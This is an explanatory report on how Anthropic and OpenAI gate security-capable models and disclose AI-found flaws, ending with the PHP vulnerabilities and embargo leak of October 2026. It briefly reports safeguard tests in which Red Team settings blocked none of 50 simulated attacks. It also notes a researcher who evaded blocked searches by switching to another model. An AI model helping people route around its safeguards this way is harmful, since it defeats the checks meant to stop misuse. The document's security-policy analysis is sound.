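On 6 October Anthropic merged the two schemes. In Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company explains that its public models block most security work and that defenders need a way past those blocks. All three tiers of the new programme include Mythos, and the tier determines which blocks the company removes. The help page for applicants, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), sets these terms:

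| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to incidents, analyzing malware, confirming suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised simulated attacks, building attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

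The tiers differed widely when Anthropic tested them on simulated multi-stage attacks, as Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. The public model's safeguards stopped every attempt at the first request. Under Defense settings, they stopped 46 of 50. Under Red Team settings, they stopped none, and the model completed 34 of the 50, the same number as with no safeguards.

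Unlike Glasswing, the new programme publishes a list of what applicants should submit. Individuals applying for Defense Access show a government identity document and describe their work. A security-testing firm that wants Red Team Access can offer a recent CVE credit, full membership of FIRST or a recognised accreditation. Smaller firms without these can qualify with a year-old business registration, two certified testers, public information about their services and evidence of recent work for a client. Government teams may also apply. A national response team has no natural place in Microsoft's programme, but here it can at least request a tier that covers its ordinary work.

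The top tier, Specialized Access, is much less open. Anthropic reviews every applicant "in depth in collaboration with the US government". Existing Glasswing members move into this tier without qualifying again for current models. Anthropic tells new applicants that running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify and that Defense Access suits most of them. A water company that Anthropic picked for Glasswing in June therefore has a higher tier than a similar company would probably get by applying now.

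An applicant's country matters too. An early October version of Anthropic's help page listed reasons for refusing an applicant, including the laws of the place where it operates, the risk that somebody might divert the model to other uses, and the risk that access "could be compelled". The company also said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A later version of the page omits the list. The concern about compulsion resembles Microsoft's reason for limiting Chinese firms, but Microsoft names a specific test, which is whether a firm has a legal duty to report flaws. An applicant to Anthropic cannot tell in advance whether its country's laws will count against it.

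### Many flaws found, few marked as fixed

Glasswing has produced two sets of figures, the first of which covers flaws that members found, mostly in their own software. By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic reported that the internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an older Claude model had helped it find two versions earlier.

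The latest total is far larger, with members finding at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. The figure comes from a survey of some members, and Anthropic thinks the true effect is at least five times greater. But fewer than half of those surveyed disclosed how many flaws they had patched, so outsiders cannot tell how much safer their software has become. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 93,450 CVEs published worldwide by early November. That is fewer than the survey total, so a large share of the members' findings cannot have their own public entries.

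The other set of figures concerns Anthropic's own scan of open-source projects, which is easier to follow because the company publishes a ledger. The latest numbers come from that ledger, from Anthropic's statements in October and from VulnCheck's analysis:

| Stage of the open-source scan | Number | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by the model | 37,966 | 2 November |
| Candidates reviewed by people | About 6,000 | 8 October |
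| Verified flaws | 5,500 | Early October |
| With maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 | 2 November |
| Marked fixed | 217 | 2 November |

Anthropic sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports, without human review, to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The ledger also contains 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings that Anthropic has withdrawn.

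Patrick Garrity, who wrote VulnCheck's analysis, calls the results "underwhelming". Only 15 more findings had been marked fixed since early September, while the ledger had grown by 4,613. The 90 days had not yet run out for most of those additions, so they are weak evidence of whether maintainers will fix them. The older reports are a better guide, because the 90 days had run out by the end of August for all 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May. Even if all 217 fixes belonged to that group, fewer than one in seven had been marked fixed by November.

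Some fixes are certainly missing from the ledger, because maintainers often repair a flaw without announcing it. Garrity attributes 442 CVEs to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes the company lists. That weakens his case somewhat, since a flaw usually gets a public record around the time its fix comes out, but a few hundred fixes are still far fewer than the thousands of reports.

His argument is stronger when he questions how many findings are real. Anthropic puts the share at 94.2 percent. Daniel Stenberg's curl project got 45 reports, and of the 34 that Garrity tallied, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity and nine still awaited a decision. Experts have searched curl's code for years, so new flaws may be unusually hard to find there, but the difference from Anthropic's figure is very large.

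Garrity reads the duplicates as a sign of delay, because the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. If he is right, the duplicates are evidence that rediscovery is now common. But some could be flaws that Anthropic's scans reported twice, and the totals don't count those separately.

Companies have found it much easier to fix flaws in code they own. In the three weeks after Claude Security came out in the spring, its users patched more than 2,100 flaws with Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview. Anthropic says this is because the companies were repairing their own code, whereas open-source projects usually have to wait for volunteers to fix flaws. On 8 October Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, and announced more help for critical infrastructure and a free scanning service for open-source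 projects.

### OpenAI's Daybreak and Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI also restricts its models for security work. Anthropic first chose a few dozen organisations for a model that nobody else could use, whereas OpenAI started with a general vetting programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, through which both individual researchers and organisations could prove who they were. Those who passed could use a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails to hunt for bugs, study malware and analyse attacks. Everyone else used the ordinary GPT-5.5. Anthropic's programme since October, with its identity checks and adjustable safeguards, looks much like OpenAI's.

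At the end of April, OpenAI restricted its specialised cyber model to verified defenders. It had earlier mocked Anthropic for limiting Mythos, according to a TechCrunch headline cited by the newsletter AppSec Santa. The newsletter took the change as proof that the industry now agreed on the problem. The change shows at least that two competitors, each with an interest in selling to as many customers as possible, had concluded that some checks were necessary.

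OpenAI followed with Daybreak in May, building it on GPT-5.5 and Codex Security, its tool for finding and repairing flaws in code. ITPro described Daybreak as OpenAI's version of Glasswing, with more emphasis on building protections into software from the start. It is meant to help developers check whether a fix works and move faster from discovery to repair, a stage at which Glasswing's open-source findings have piled up. OpenAI said it would combine these abilities with "trust, verification, proportional safeguards, and accountability".

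The US government has also had a say in OpenAI's list. On the day Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to selected American organisations, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the government had asked OpenAI to limit the release to vetted partners. This request concerned a new release, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw models that customers were already using. In both cases, an organisation that met the company's requirements could still fail to get the model.

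### The head start and who gets it

In June, Axios called the two companies "kingmakers" of the security industry. Security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now they also compete on access to models. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could use Mythos Preview from the first day, while smaller rivals had to lobby for it. Palo Alto Networks soon published a release with more than five times its usual number of patches. Competitors without the model had to find their own flaws more slowly and would have to explain the delay to customers.

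Independent researchers were at a similar disadvantage. Many make their living from rewards for reporting flaws, and they earn nothing for a flaw that a Glasswing member finds first. From April they could apply for reduced safeguards on Opus and Sonnet, but Mythos did not open to individuals until October. Glasswing members had a six-month head start over them, during which Anthropic released a successor to the original model.

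Both companies also sell access to their restricted models. Axios observed that limiting access let them make money from dangerous abilities while keeping those abilities away from attackers, at a time when both were considering going public. ITPro noted that some people saw Anthropic's caution as at least partly a marketing move. That suspicion is hard to test, since Anthropic would describe the model as extremely powerful whether it was giving an honest warning or making a sales pitch.

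In defense of restricting access, Anthropic said in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. It warned that if someone released one anyway, almost anybody could exploit flawed software cheaply. It also argued that others benefit when large vendors get access first, because a repair to a widely used browser or operating system protects everyone who installs the update.

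This is a good reason not to give the model to everyone, and to start with Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, whose repairs reach billions of devices. It is a much weaker reason to give one bank or security vendor the model six months before another. A bank that finds flaws in its own internal systems protects only its own customers. The argument also gets weaker as other models catch up. When Anthropic's safeguards blocked Madhavapeddy's search in August, he ran it on a Chinese model instead, so the restriction inconvenienced a defender without stopping anyone who wanted to find flaws.

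Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually be the best place for this work. Under its October rules, the company still decides who may join, reviews top-tier applicants with one government, and can narrow or withdraw a member's access at its "sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies.

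## How Anthropic and OpenAI report flaws to the people who must fix them

Anthropic and OpenAI also use their own models to search other people's software for flaws, and each has a written policy for reporting what it finds to the maintainers. Anthropic's policy sets deadlines, and on 16 November 2026 the company announced that it would cut most of them by a third to two thirds. OpenAI's policy has no fixed deadlines.

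### From candidate to report at Anthropic

Anthropic's process starts when a Claude model finds a candidate, meaning a crash or suspected flaw, usually in an open-source program. Six outside security firms reproduce the candidates, judge whether they are real flaws and how severe they are, and write reports for the maintainers. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, each report must say that AI found the flaw and should include a suggested patch where possible. Before sending many reports to one project, the company tries to agree with the maintainers on a pace they can sustain.

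Anthropic also adds an entry to its public ledger. At first the entry shows little more than a date and a hash, a string of characters computed from the details of the finding that reveals nothing about the flaw. When the company later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the one in the ledger.

By 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard showed 5,087 reports to 680 projects. Most of them, 3,225, had gone directly to maintainers without the outside firms' independent check. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, but the figure is still hard to reconcile with the policy, which says that a human researcher has generally confirmed each finding.

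Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the reports and patched 629 of the flaws. VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes in the ledger on the same date, possibly because entries stay partly sealed until their disclosure windows close. By the higher count, up to four in ten of the flaws that Anthropic had reported by late May could now be patched, compared with fewer than one in seven by VulnCheck's count.

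### The new deadlines

The new deadlines apply to reports that Anthropic sends on or after 1 January 2027. Reports already open on that date keep the old ones. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, sets the two side by side:

| Event | Old deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of a high or critical flaw | 90 days after the report | 30 days |
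| Publication of any other flaw | 90 days after the report | 45 days |
| Call to an outside coordinator if the maintainer is silent | 30 days after the report | 15 days |
| Full technical details once a patch is out | 45 days after the patch | 30 days |
| Publication of a flaw under attack | 7 days | 7 days |

Maintainers who are making progress as the deadline approaches can ask for 14 more days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. Anthropic will negotiate a separate timetable for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure, and for flaws that can only be removed by changing a technical standard. When one mistake appears in many projects, the company aims to give every maintainer time to respond before it publishes.

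The company also generally accepts the maintainer's rating of a flaw's severity. This had no effect on the deadline when every flaw got 90 days, but from January, a maintainer who rates a flaw medium instead of high will get 15 more days.

Anthropic's old policy said that it would share details of a flaw after 90 days or when a patch came out, whichever was first, but also that it would wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full details. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* called these statements contradictory. The new policy repeats both with shorter periods. They are compatible if Anthropic means to publish an outline with the patch and the full analysis a month later, but the policy doesn't say so.

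Anthropic has not kept to its own 90-day deadline so far. In June, Garrity found ten flaws that were still secret after more than 90 days, and 168 more that were due to pass the deadline within a month. In November, the company was still withholding overdue reports of high-severity and critical flaws. It is now giving the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days, after which it says it will publish. Until it publishes, maintainers have some reason to treat its deadlines as flexible.

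### How often do two finders hit the same flaw?

Anthropic's main reason for the change is the risk of others rediscovering the same flaws. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) argues that a 90-day window made sense when a flaw could be expected to stay private for months, which is no longer true. The company says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, but gives no rate.

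Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that an entry marked "duplicate" in the company's ledger repeats another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck took the many duplicates as a sign that other people were reaching the flaws first, but they don't show that. Findings that someone else had already reported can appear among the withdrawn entries, which also include retractions and entries whose details Anthropic edited.

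*AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a test in which the security company Echo gave three AI models the same code from three widely used open-source projects. After Echo removed repeats and false alarms, 121 potential issues remained. Of these, 100 were each found by a single model, 20 by two models, and one by all three. *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026) describes an earlier comparison of AI security tools, which agreed on only 5 percent of findings.

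A finder needs to know how many of its own discoveries somebody else could make, and by that measure these results favor secrecy less than they seem to. Counting each shared issue once for every model that found it, Echo's test produced 143 discoveries. In 43 of those cases, or 30 percent, another model had made the same discovery. Each model was compared with only two others, and attackers can run more models and run them repeatedly. However, Echo is a vendor that tested three projects, and many of the issues turned out to be minor.

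Individual cases suggest much more rediscovery in heavily studied software. OpenAI found a flaw in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla patched it two days before the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin. Five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox then withdrew, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026). Several of them had probably been relying on the same flaw. According to Garrity, the security firm AISLE had found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it.

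The chance that someone else will find the same flaw probably depends on how many people are searching the code. If so, keeping a flaw secret for 90 days is much riskier in Firefox than in a little-known library, although Anthropic's policy treats them alike.

The argument from rediscovery also applies to the time before a report is sent. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by that route. Some of the others were duplicates or already known, and Anthropic says many real flaws are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. No deadline limits how long they can wait. In June, Garrity estimated Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to clear its backlog at its pace at the time.

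### Google's slower timetable

Three days before Anthropic's announcement, Google's Project Zero also changed its policy, for much the same reason. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that the team now finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year. The team will publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it. This deadline will shorten to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028. With few exceptions, it will apply whether or not a fix exists.

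Google is taking more than a year to shorten its deadline to 30 days because software vendors warned that a sudden cut would expose unrepaired flaws while they were still improving their processes. Vendors might also fix the flaws Google reports before more severe ones from finders with longer deadlines, or decide they could not meet the deadline and stop trying. Anthropic is making the full cut for serious flaws in one step, so it will encounter these problems first if the vendors are right.

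Anthropic allows less time to fix serious flaws because they can do more harm, while Google uses one deadline for everything it reports. Silvanovich objects that severity doesn't affect whether attackers will find a flaw. Both arguments are sound, but Google's Project Zero reports only flaws of substantial severity, so it has less need for a second deadline.

Google and Anthropic also disagree about when to publish details of a flaw after it is patched. Google used to wait 30 days but no longer does, because attackers can now work out the details from the patch almost immediately. Anthropic still waits, to give users time to install the update. Google seems to be closer to the truth about skilled attackers, since the cohttp maintainer's agent could build a working attack from a general idea of the problem. The delay may still hold back less capable attackers, but it also keeps useful information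 from defenders.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw. The median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Vendors may need that long, or they may be using the time they are given. The survey also found that three vendors had been shipping fixes for their own code at many times their earlier rate, which suggests at least some companies can speed up when they choose to.

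### OpenAI's open-ended policy

OpenAI introduced its policy in June 2025. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) described the policy's timelines as "open-ended by default" because OpenAI expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, that would take longer to resolve. Anthropic later cited AI progress as a reason to give maintainers less time.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) still set no publication deadline in the version on the company's website in July 2026, which was dated 22 September 2025. A security engineer reviews each finding from an automated system before OpenAI sends it privately to the maintainer. OpenAI usually needs the maintainer's consent to publish, but it can go ahead without it if attackers are using the flaw, if the maintainer can't be reached or has not acted with "appropriate diligence", if the law requires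 disclosure, or if the company considers publication essential to protect people.

OpenAI may also inform response teams and government bodies, inside or outside the United States, without the maintainer's consent. It can therefore warn a national response team about a flaw before the public knows, but this gives no team a right to a warning.

OpenAI's approach is easier for overworked volunteers but worse for the customers of a company that keeps putting off a repair, because the company has no deadline. Even Trail of Bits, a security firm that works with OpenAI, sets a 90-day deadline in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

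### Maintainers under strain

In the April discussion "Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age", on a mailing list for open-source security, Jeremy Stanley wrote that his projects' processes were "bursting at the seams". The projects already kept flaws secret for at most 90 days, but handling so many reports in private was causing accidents in which flaws became public before a fix was ready or before the makers of Linux distributions had enough warning. In a follow-up message, Stanley explained that developers were also giving details of secret flaws to public AI services to get help with repairs.

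Stanley considered making reports public as soon as they arrived, because more people could then help and little would be lost if others were finding the same bugs with the same models. Colleagues replied that some AI providers promise by contract not to pass on what customers type, that new data takes about six months to reach a model, and that searching code with AI still takes time and money. He decided for the time being to keep advising people to use embargoes only when necessary. The argument about cost is weaker now, since the cheapest of Echo's three searches cost about $22.

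A different problem for programmes that pay for reports has been that many of the reports are wrong. On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its bounty programme for open-source software, which covers projects such as the Go programming language. Google said that automated submissions had risen sharply and that "the vast majority" were invalid, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). It promised an update in early 2027 and directed researchers to other programmes, including one that pays for security improvements. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, had already split its bounty into a public and a private scheme in July after receiving large numbers of AI-generated reports, according to *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026).

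By contrast, most of the reports that rclone received needed attention. The prospect of a reward may explain part of the difference, because someone who submits hundreds of machine-written reports needs only one to pay off. Good reports can also overwhelm a project. By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*.

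### Patch the Planet and OSS Scanner

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer to help maintainers, but they divide the work differently. OpenAI launched Patch the Planet with Trail of Bits in June 2026. Engineers first ask a project's maintainers what help they want. They then search the code with OpenAI's models, reproduce each suspected flaw, check it against the project's documentation, remove duplicates and reassess severity. A person reviews every finding before it reaches a maintainer. The engineers also write patches and tests, while the maintainers decide which patches to accept and how to disclose the flaws.

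The first round covered 19 projects, including curl, Python and Go. By the launch date, the engineers had found hundreds of security issues and the projects had accepted dozens of patches. OpenAI also gives participants ChatGPT Pro, credits for using its models and conditional access to its security tool. Any maintainer can apply, but the launch announcement lists no selection criteria. The programme needs skilled engineers for every project, so it will be hard to extend to thousands of small projects.

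Anthropic's OSS Scanner, launched on 8 October, sends reports of suspected flaws straight to maintainers without human review. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that people could not review candidate flaws as fast as the models found them. Projects that join get free, regular scans by Anthropic's strongest models. Each report explains the suspected flaw and how to reproduce it, and includes a proposed fix when the model has one. Maintainers can tell the scanner what to test and how to rate severity, and they can pause the reports or leave the service.

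Cornelißen (2026), in *OSS Scanner*, objects that this moves the checking from Anthropic to the maintainers, and helps them only if they have time to do it. The quality of the reports partly answers this objection. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reports that penetration testers examined 97 findings rated high or critical from an early version, covering 48 projects. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Pogorelec that the raw reports were as good as those from people, and sometimes better.

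Still, few small projects will benefit. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the service accepts established projects that are critical to infrastructure or users' security. It also considers how many other projects depend on them and how exposed they are to attacks over the internet. New projects don't usually qualify. Anthropic says it built the service for teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, which rules out many of the volunteers who most need help.

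The new 30-day and 45-day deadlines do not apply to findings that no person has reviewed. At launch, Anthropic said that these findings carried no mandatory deadline, but that a disclosure window could begin if Anthropic later confirmed one. A project can therefore join without facing dozens of deadlines at once.

### Short windows and unpaid maintainers

Suppose one person maintains a library in their spare time and has lost interest in it. If Anthropic reports a serious flaw and gets no answer, it will call in a coordinator after 15 days and publish the flaw after 30. This is probably better for users than the old policy, because another 60 days of silence would not have produced a fix, and an attacker could have found the flaw in the meantime. After publication, companies that include the library in their products can repair it themselves or remove it.

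A small team that answers promptly but has ten other reports to deal with can get only 14 more days, for a total of 44. After that, Anthropic may publish a flaw the team still plans to fix. Many users could not act on that information. A hospital, for example, usually can't repair its own scanner and may not know which libraries the scanner contains.

Anthropic says that models can now help write fixes, and in May it reported that a serious flaw took about two weeks to fix on average. But maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported, so the average left out the slower repairs. Volunteers also can't safely accept an AI-written patch without studying it. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six complex flaws and found that few patches fully succeeded.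 The models often closed only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, and sometimes changed how the program behaved. These results may overstate the problem, because Mythos is stronger than Opus and most flaws are simpler than these six.

For these teams, a shorter deadline will probably help users only if someone is also provided to do the work. Patch the Planet provides people for a small number of projects. According to TNW (2026), Anthropic has put $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security that, among other things, gives grants for patching flaws in widely used projects. But credits pay for running models, and maintainers still have to find time to review the patches.

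## The PHP flaws of October 2026 and OpenAI's five-stage plan

PHP is a free programming language that, by some estimates, runs more than 70 percent of all websites. Volunteers and paid developers maintain its security, with funding from the non-profit PHP Foundation. In August 2026 they learned that an outsider could take control of a web server through PHP without a password. They worked on a fix in secret for ten weeks, eventually with close to 100 vendors, but the secret came out two days before the planned release. OpenAI, whose model had helped find the flaw, used the experience to propose a plan for handling flaws of this size, including criteria for whom to tell first.

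### Two years without a repair

In 2024, PHP had its first outside security audit in years. The Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body, commissioned it, and the firm Quarkslab spent two months on it, according to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). The budget was tight, so the auditors concentrated on the most critical parts of the code. While fixing one of the problems they reported, a Foundation developer noticed the first signs of another, which turned out to be the more serious of the two PHP flaws.

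The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes what followed. Somebody suggested that an attacker might be able to use the flaw, but nobody found a way, and problems with clearer consequences took priority. The security team designed several repairs. Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*, lists their drawbacks: one would have broken existing programs, another might have let attackers knock servers offline, and another required changes to thousands of add-ons that other people maintain. The team decided by consensus and couldn't agree, so work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames the team's way of making decisions and its lack of resources. The team has since begun to allow majority decisions.

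No disclosure deadline applied in those two years, because no outside finder had reported the flaw. A finder with a 90-day deadline would probably have forced the team to pick one of its imperfect repairs. A maintainer who finds a flaw internally has no such deadline and can leave the flaw open until someone else finds it.

### Calif, OpenAI and Wiz

The Foundation got PHP into Patch the Planet, OpenAI's programme of help for open-source projects, and the security firm Calif began an audit on 30 July 2026. Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, interviewed the engineer who received the firm's first message. Calif asked for an urgent meeting and already had a small working attack. Calif sent its formal report on 11 August. The cause was the problem PHP's developers had noticed in 2024, and an attacker needed no special conditions to exploit it.

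OpenAI reported the same cause on the same day. Wiz sent further ways of attacking PHP on 24 August, and OpenAI sent more on 18 September. OpenAI credits Wiz with finding both flaws independently.

Wiz's report is better evidence of rediscovery than the two that Calif and OpenAI made on the same day, 13 days earlier, because Calif had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a programme run by OpenAI. PHP had also been scanned with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but according to the PHP Foundation, the reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz were what made the full danger clear. Even a strong model can therefore leave a serious flaw for others to recognise.

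From 11 August the repair was the top priority for everyone the Foundation paid to work on security. The flaws were in the parts of PHP that manage memory and handle errors, which nearly every request to a website uses, so a careless repair could have broken a large share of the web. Several people worked on it full time, and eventually around the clock, including weekends. Ordinary reports kept coming during this work, and between 1 July and mid-October the security team published 15 CVEs and had to check over 100 other reports that were wrong, repeated a known problem or described something nobody could reproduce.

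The repair took 71 days from Calif's report to release. Under the deadline that Anthropic will apply from January, a finder would publish a flaw this serious after 30 days, or 44 if the maintainers were making progress. For PHP, the 44-day limit would have fallen on 24 September, almost four weeks before the repair came out. Anthropic might have agreed to a longer timetable for PHP. But even with paid staff, outside experts and a strong reason to hurry, the PHP team needed most of the traditional 90 days.

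### Who heard before the release

Apart from the finders, the first to know were companies that could prepare protections, such as Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites. Next were the distributors, who package PHP for the various versions of Linux and for cloud services. PHP's users mostly get their updates from a distributor or a hosting company, so publishing new code would not have been enough to protect websites. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) quotes Nils Adermann, a board member of the Foundation, as saying that close to 100 vendors were working under the embargo by release day. Some joined late. Chainguard, which supplies ready-made versions of open-source software, says it got the full details on 17 October, four days before the release.

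Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, reports that OpenAI and its partners also brought in unnamed "international partners" and three American government bodies: the White House's Super Intelligence Force, the Office of the National Cyber Director, and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, according to the Washington Examiner, so it can't have had more than 17 days' notice. Calif's report was already more than seven weeks old on 4 October.

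The EU agency ENISA may have been one of the partners. EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) cites a joint statement that ENISA put out on the flaws. But the statement gives the time PHP released its updates, so it came out afterwards and doesn't show that ENISA had early notice.

Everyone else, from national response teams outside the group of partners to owners of small online shops, learned of the flaws from the leak, the announcement or the release. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), website operators spent release day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new package and how to confirm that it had been installed.

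### Six days in October

The secrecy held until the last week. Times are in UTC:

| When | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October | One of the original researchers tells Chainguard that something is coming in PHP. That night Chainguard finds the flaw independently. | Barnes |
| 17 October | Chainguard gets the full details and helps test the repair. | Barnes |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempted attack. | InfoQ |
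| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE identifiers circulate on forums and social media. The Foundation moves the release from 22 to 21 October. | Constantin |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake. | Constantin |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes repaired versions of PHP. | Barnes |
| 21 October, 13:40 | The PHP project publishes the repair. | EconoTimes |

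The attempt Amazon recorded came three days before anyone posted the identifiers, so the leaks don't easily explain it. It may have been a researcher testing, or an attacker who found the flaw alone or heard about it from somebody inside the embargo. If it was an attacker, secrecy had failed before the first rumour.

The forum user who broke the news apparently did not mean to cause trouble. According to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, the user said they did not know of any restrictions and that the post "clearly backfired in a pretty wild fashion". The rumours contained no technical details, and they gave the wrong release time and a severity score of 10.0 instead of 9.2. Even so, anyone with a good AI model now knew which program to search for flaws. By the next morning, while the patch was still hours away, *Critical PHP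 Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) had reported the leak to a general security audience.

The Foundation brought the release forward by only one day because distributors were still packaging the fix. Publishing immediately would have shown attackers where the flaws were while many users had no easy way to update.

Calif's video did more damage. It showed the firm's attack working against multiple targets, and copies kept circulating after Calif deleted it. The Foundation says the video sped up other people's attempts to write an attack (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). The Foundation saw several of these attempts circulate that evening but found none that worked. It accepts that Calif published the video by mistake.

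### Was Chainguard right to publish early?

Chainguard released the patch deliberately. The Foundation had given Chainguard the patch in advance so that the company's users could update as soon as it was published. The Foundation says that by publishing about six hours early, Chainguard let any attacker "study the fix in binary form" while other PHP users waited, and disregarded weeks of work by many parties. Chainguard did not answer Greig's questions, but its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, explained the decision on LinkedIn the next day.

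Lorenc apologised for adding to the maintainers' stress and gave three reasons for publishing early. Chainguard had found the flaw and built an attack with very little effort. Much about the upcoming fix was already public. And on Tuesday night, Lorenc says, several security vendors in the disclosure group confirmed that they had seen exploits in the wild, which under the usual guidelines permits an early release. He decided to publish after a video call with other researchers, told the group immediately, and made the fixed versions free to everyone.

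Adermann, who wrote the Foundation's statement, replied that this misrepresents what happened. He said that vendors had reported only people "probing, trying to exploit", and that nobody had reported a successful attack by the time of the release. He also said that Chainguard acted without communicating with the PHP team.

Other companies' records support Adermann on the first point. Amazon logged an attempt and Cloudflare later reported attempts, but neither is evidence that an attack succeeded before the release. On the second point, both men could be right if Lorenc told the vendors' group and nobody from PHP saw the message in time. Barnes notes that neither man says exactly who heard, or when. Barnes thinks the decision was wrong, and argues that no embargo could last if probing were enough to end it, since somebody is always probing.

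Lorenc's first argument is the better one. On 16 October his company knew only that something was coming in PHP, and it found the flaw that same night with its own tools, an AI model and a basic prompt. The cohttp maintainer had a similar experience, but PHP is one of the most widely used programs on the internet. By the evening of 20 October thousands of people had the same hint, so the embargo then offered very little protection against a skilled attacker.

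But that is a reason for the whole group to publish sooner. A single company's early release protects the people who use its versions of PHP and exposes everyone who gets PHP elsewhere. If Chainguard had waited, its customers would have got the fixes only about six hours later. Broadcom (2026), which sells similar packages, says it held its own packages back until the PHP project published, then released them less than an hour later.

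Lorenc says his company now deals with hundreds of disclosures a day and calls this "the new normal for the industry". *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026), from the large Linux distributor Red Hat, argues instead that the speed of AI does not remove the need for a process run by people and based on trust.

### Sites offline, and servers nobody will patch

Krazit (2026) reports in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that many operators with no patch to install switched their sites off before the release as a precaution. Greig counts hundreds of sites that companies and governments took down on 21 October. This was sensible for organisations outside the early group, but their users lost the service. Vendors with early notice could test a filter or an updated package in advance.

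The number of servers at risk is uncertain. An analysis by VirusTotal, a Google service that studies malicious files, identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, about 15 percent, showed a version that no longer gets security fixes. Only 85,000 showed the newest releases available just before the emergency patches. These figures count addresses where PHP is visible, but not all of them are open to attack, and one address can host many websites.

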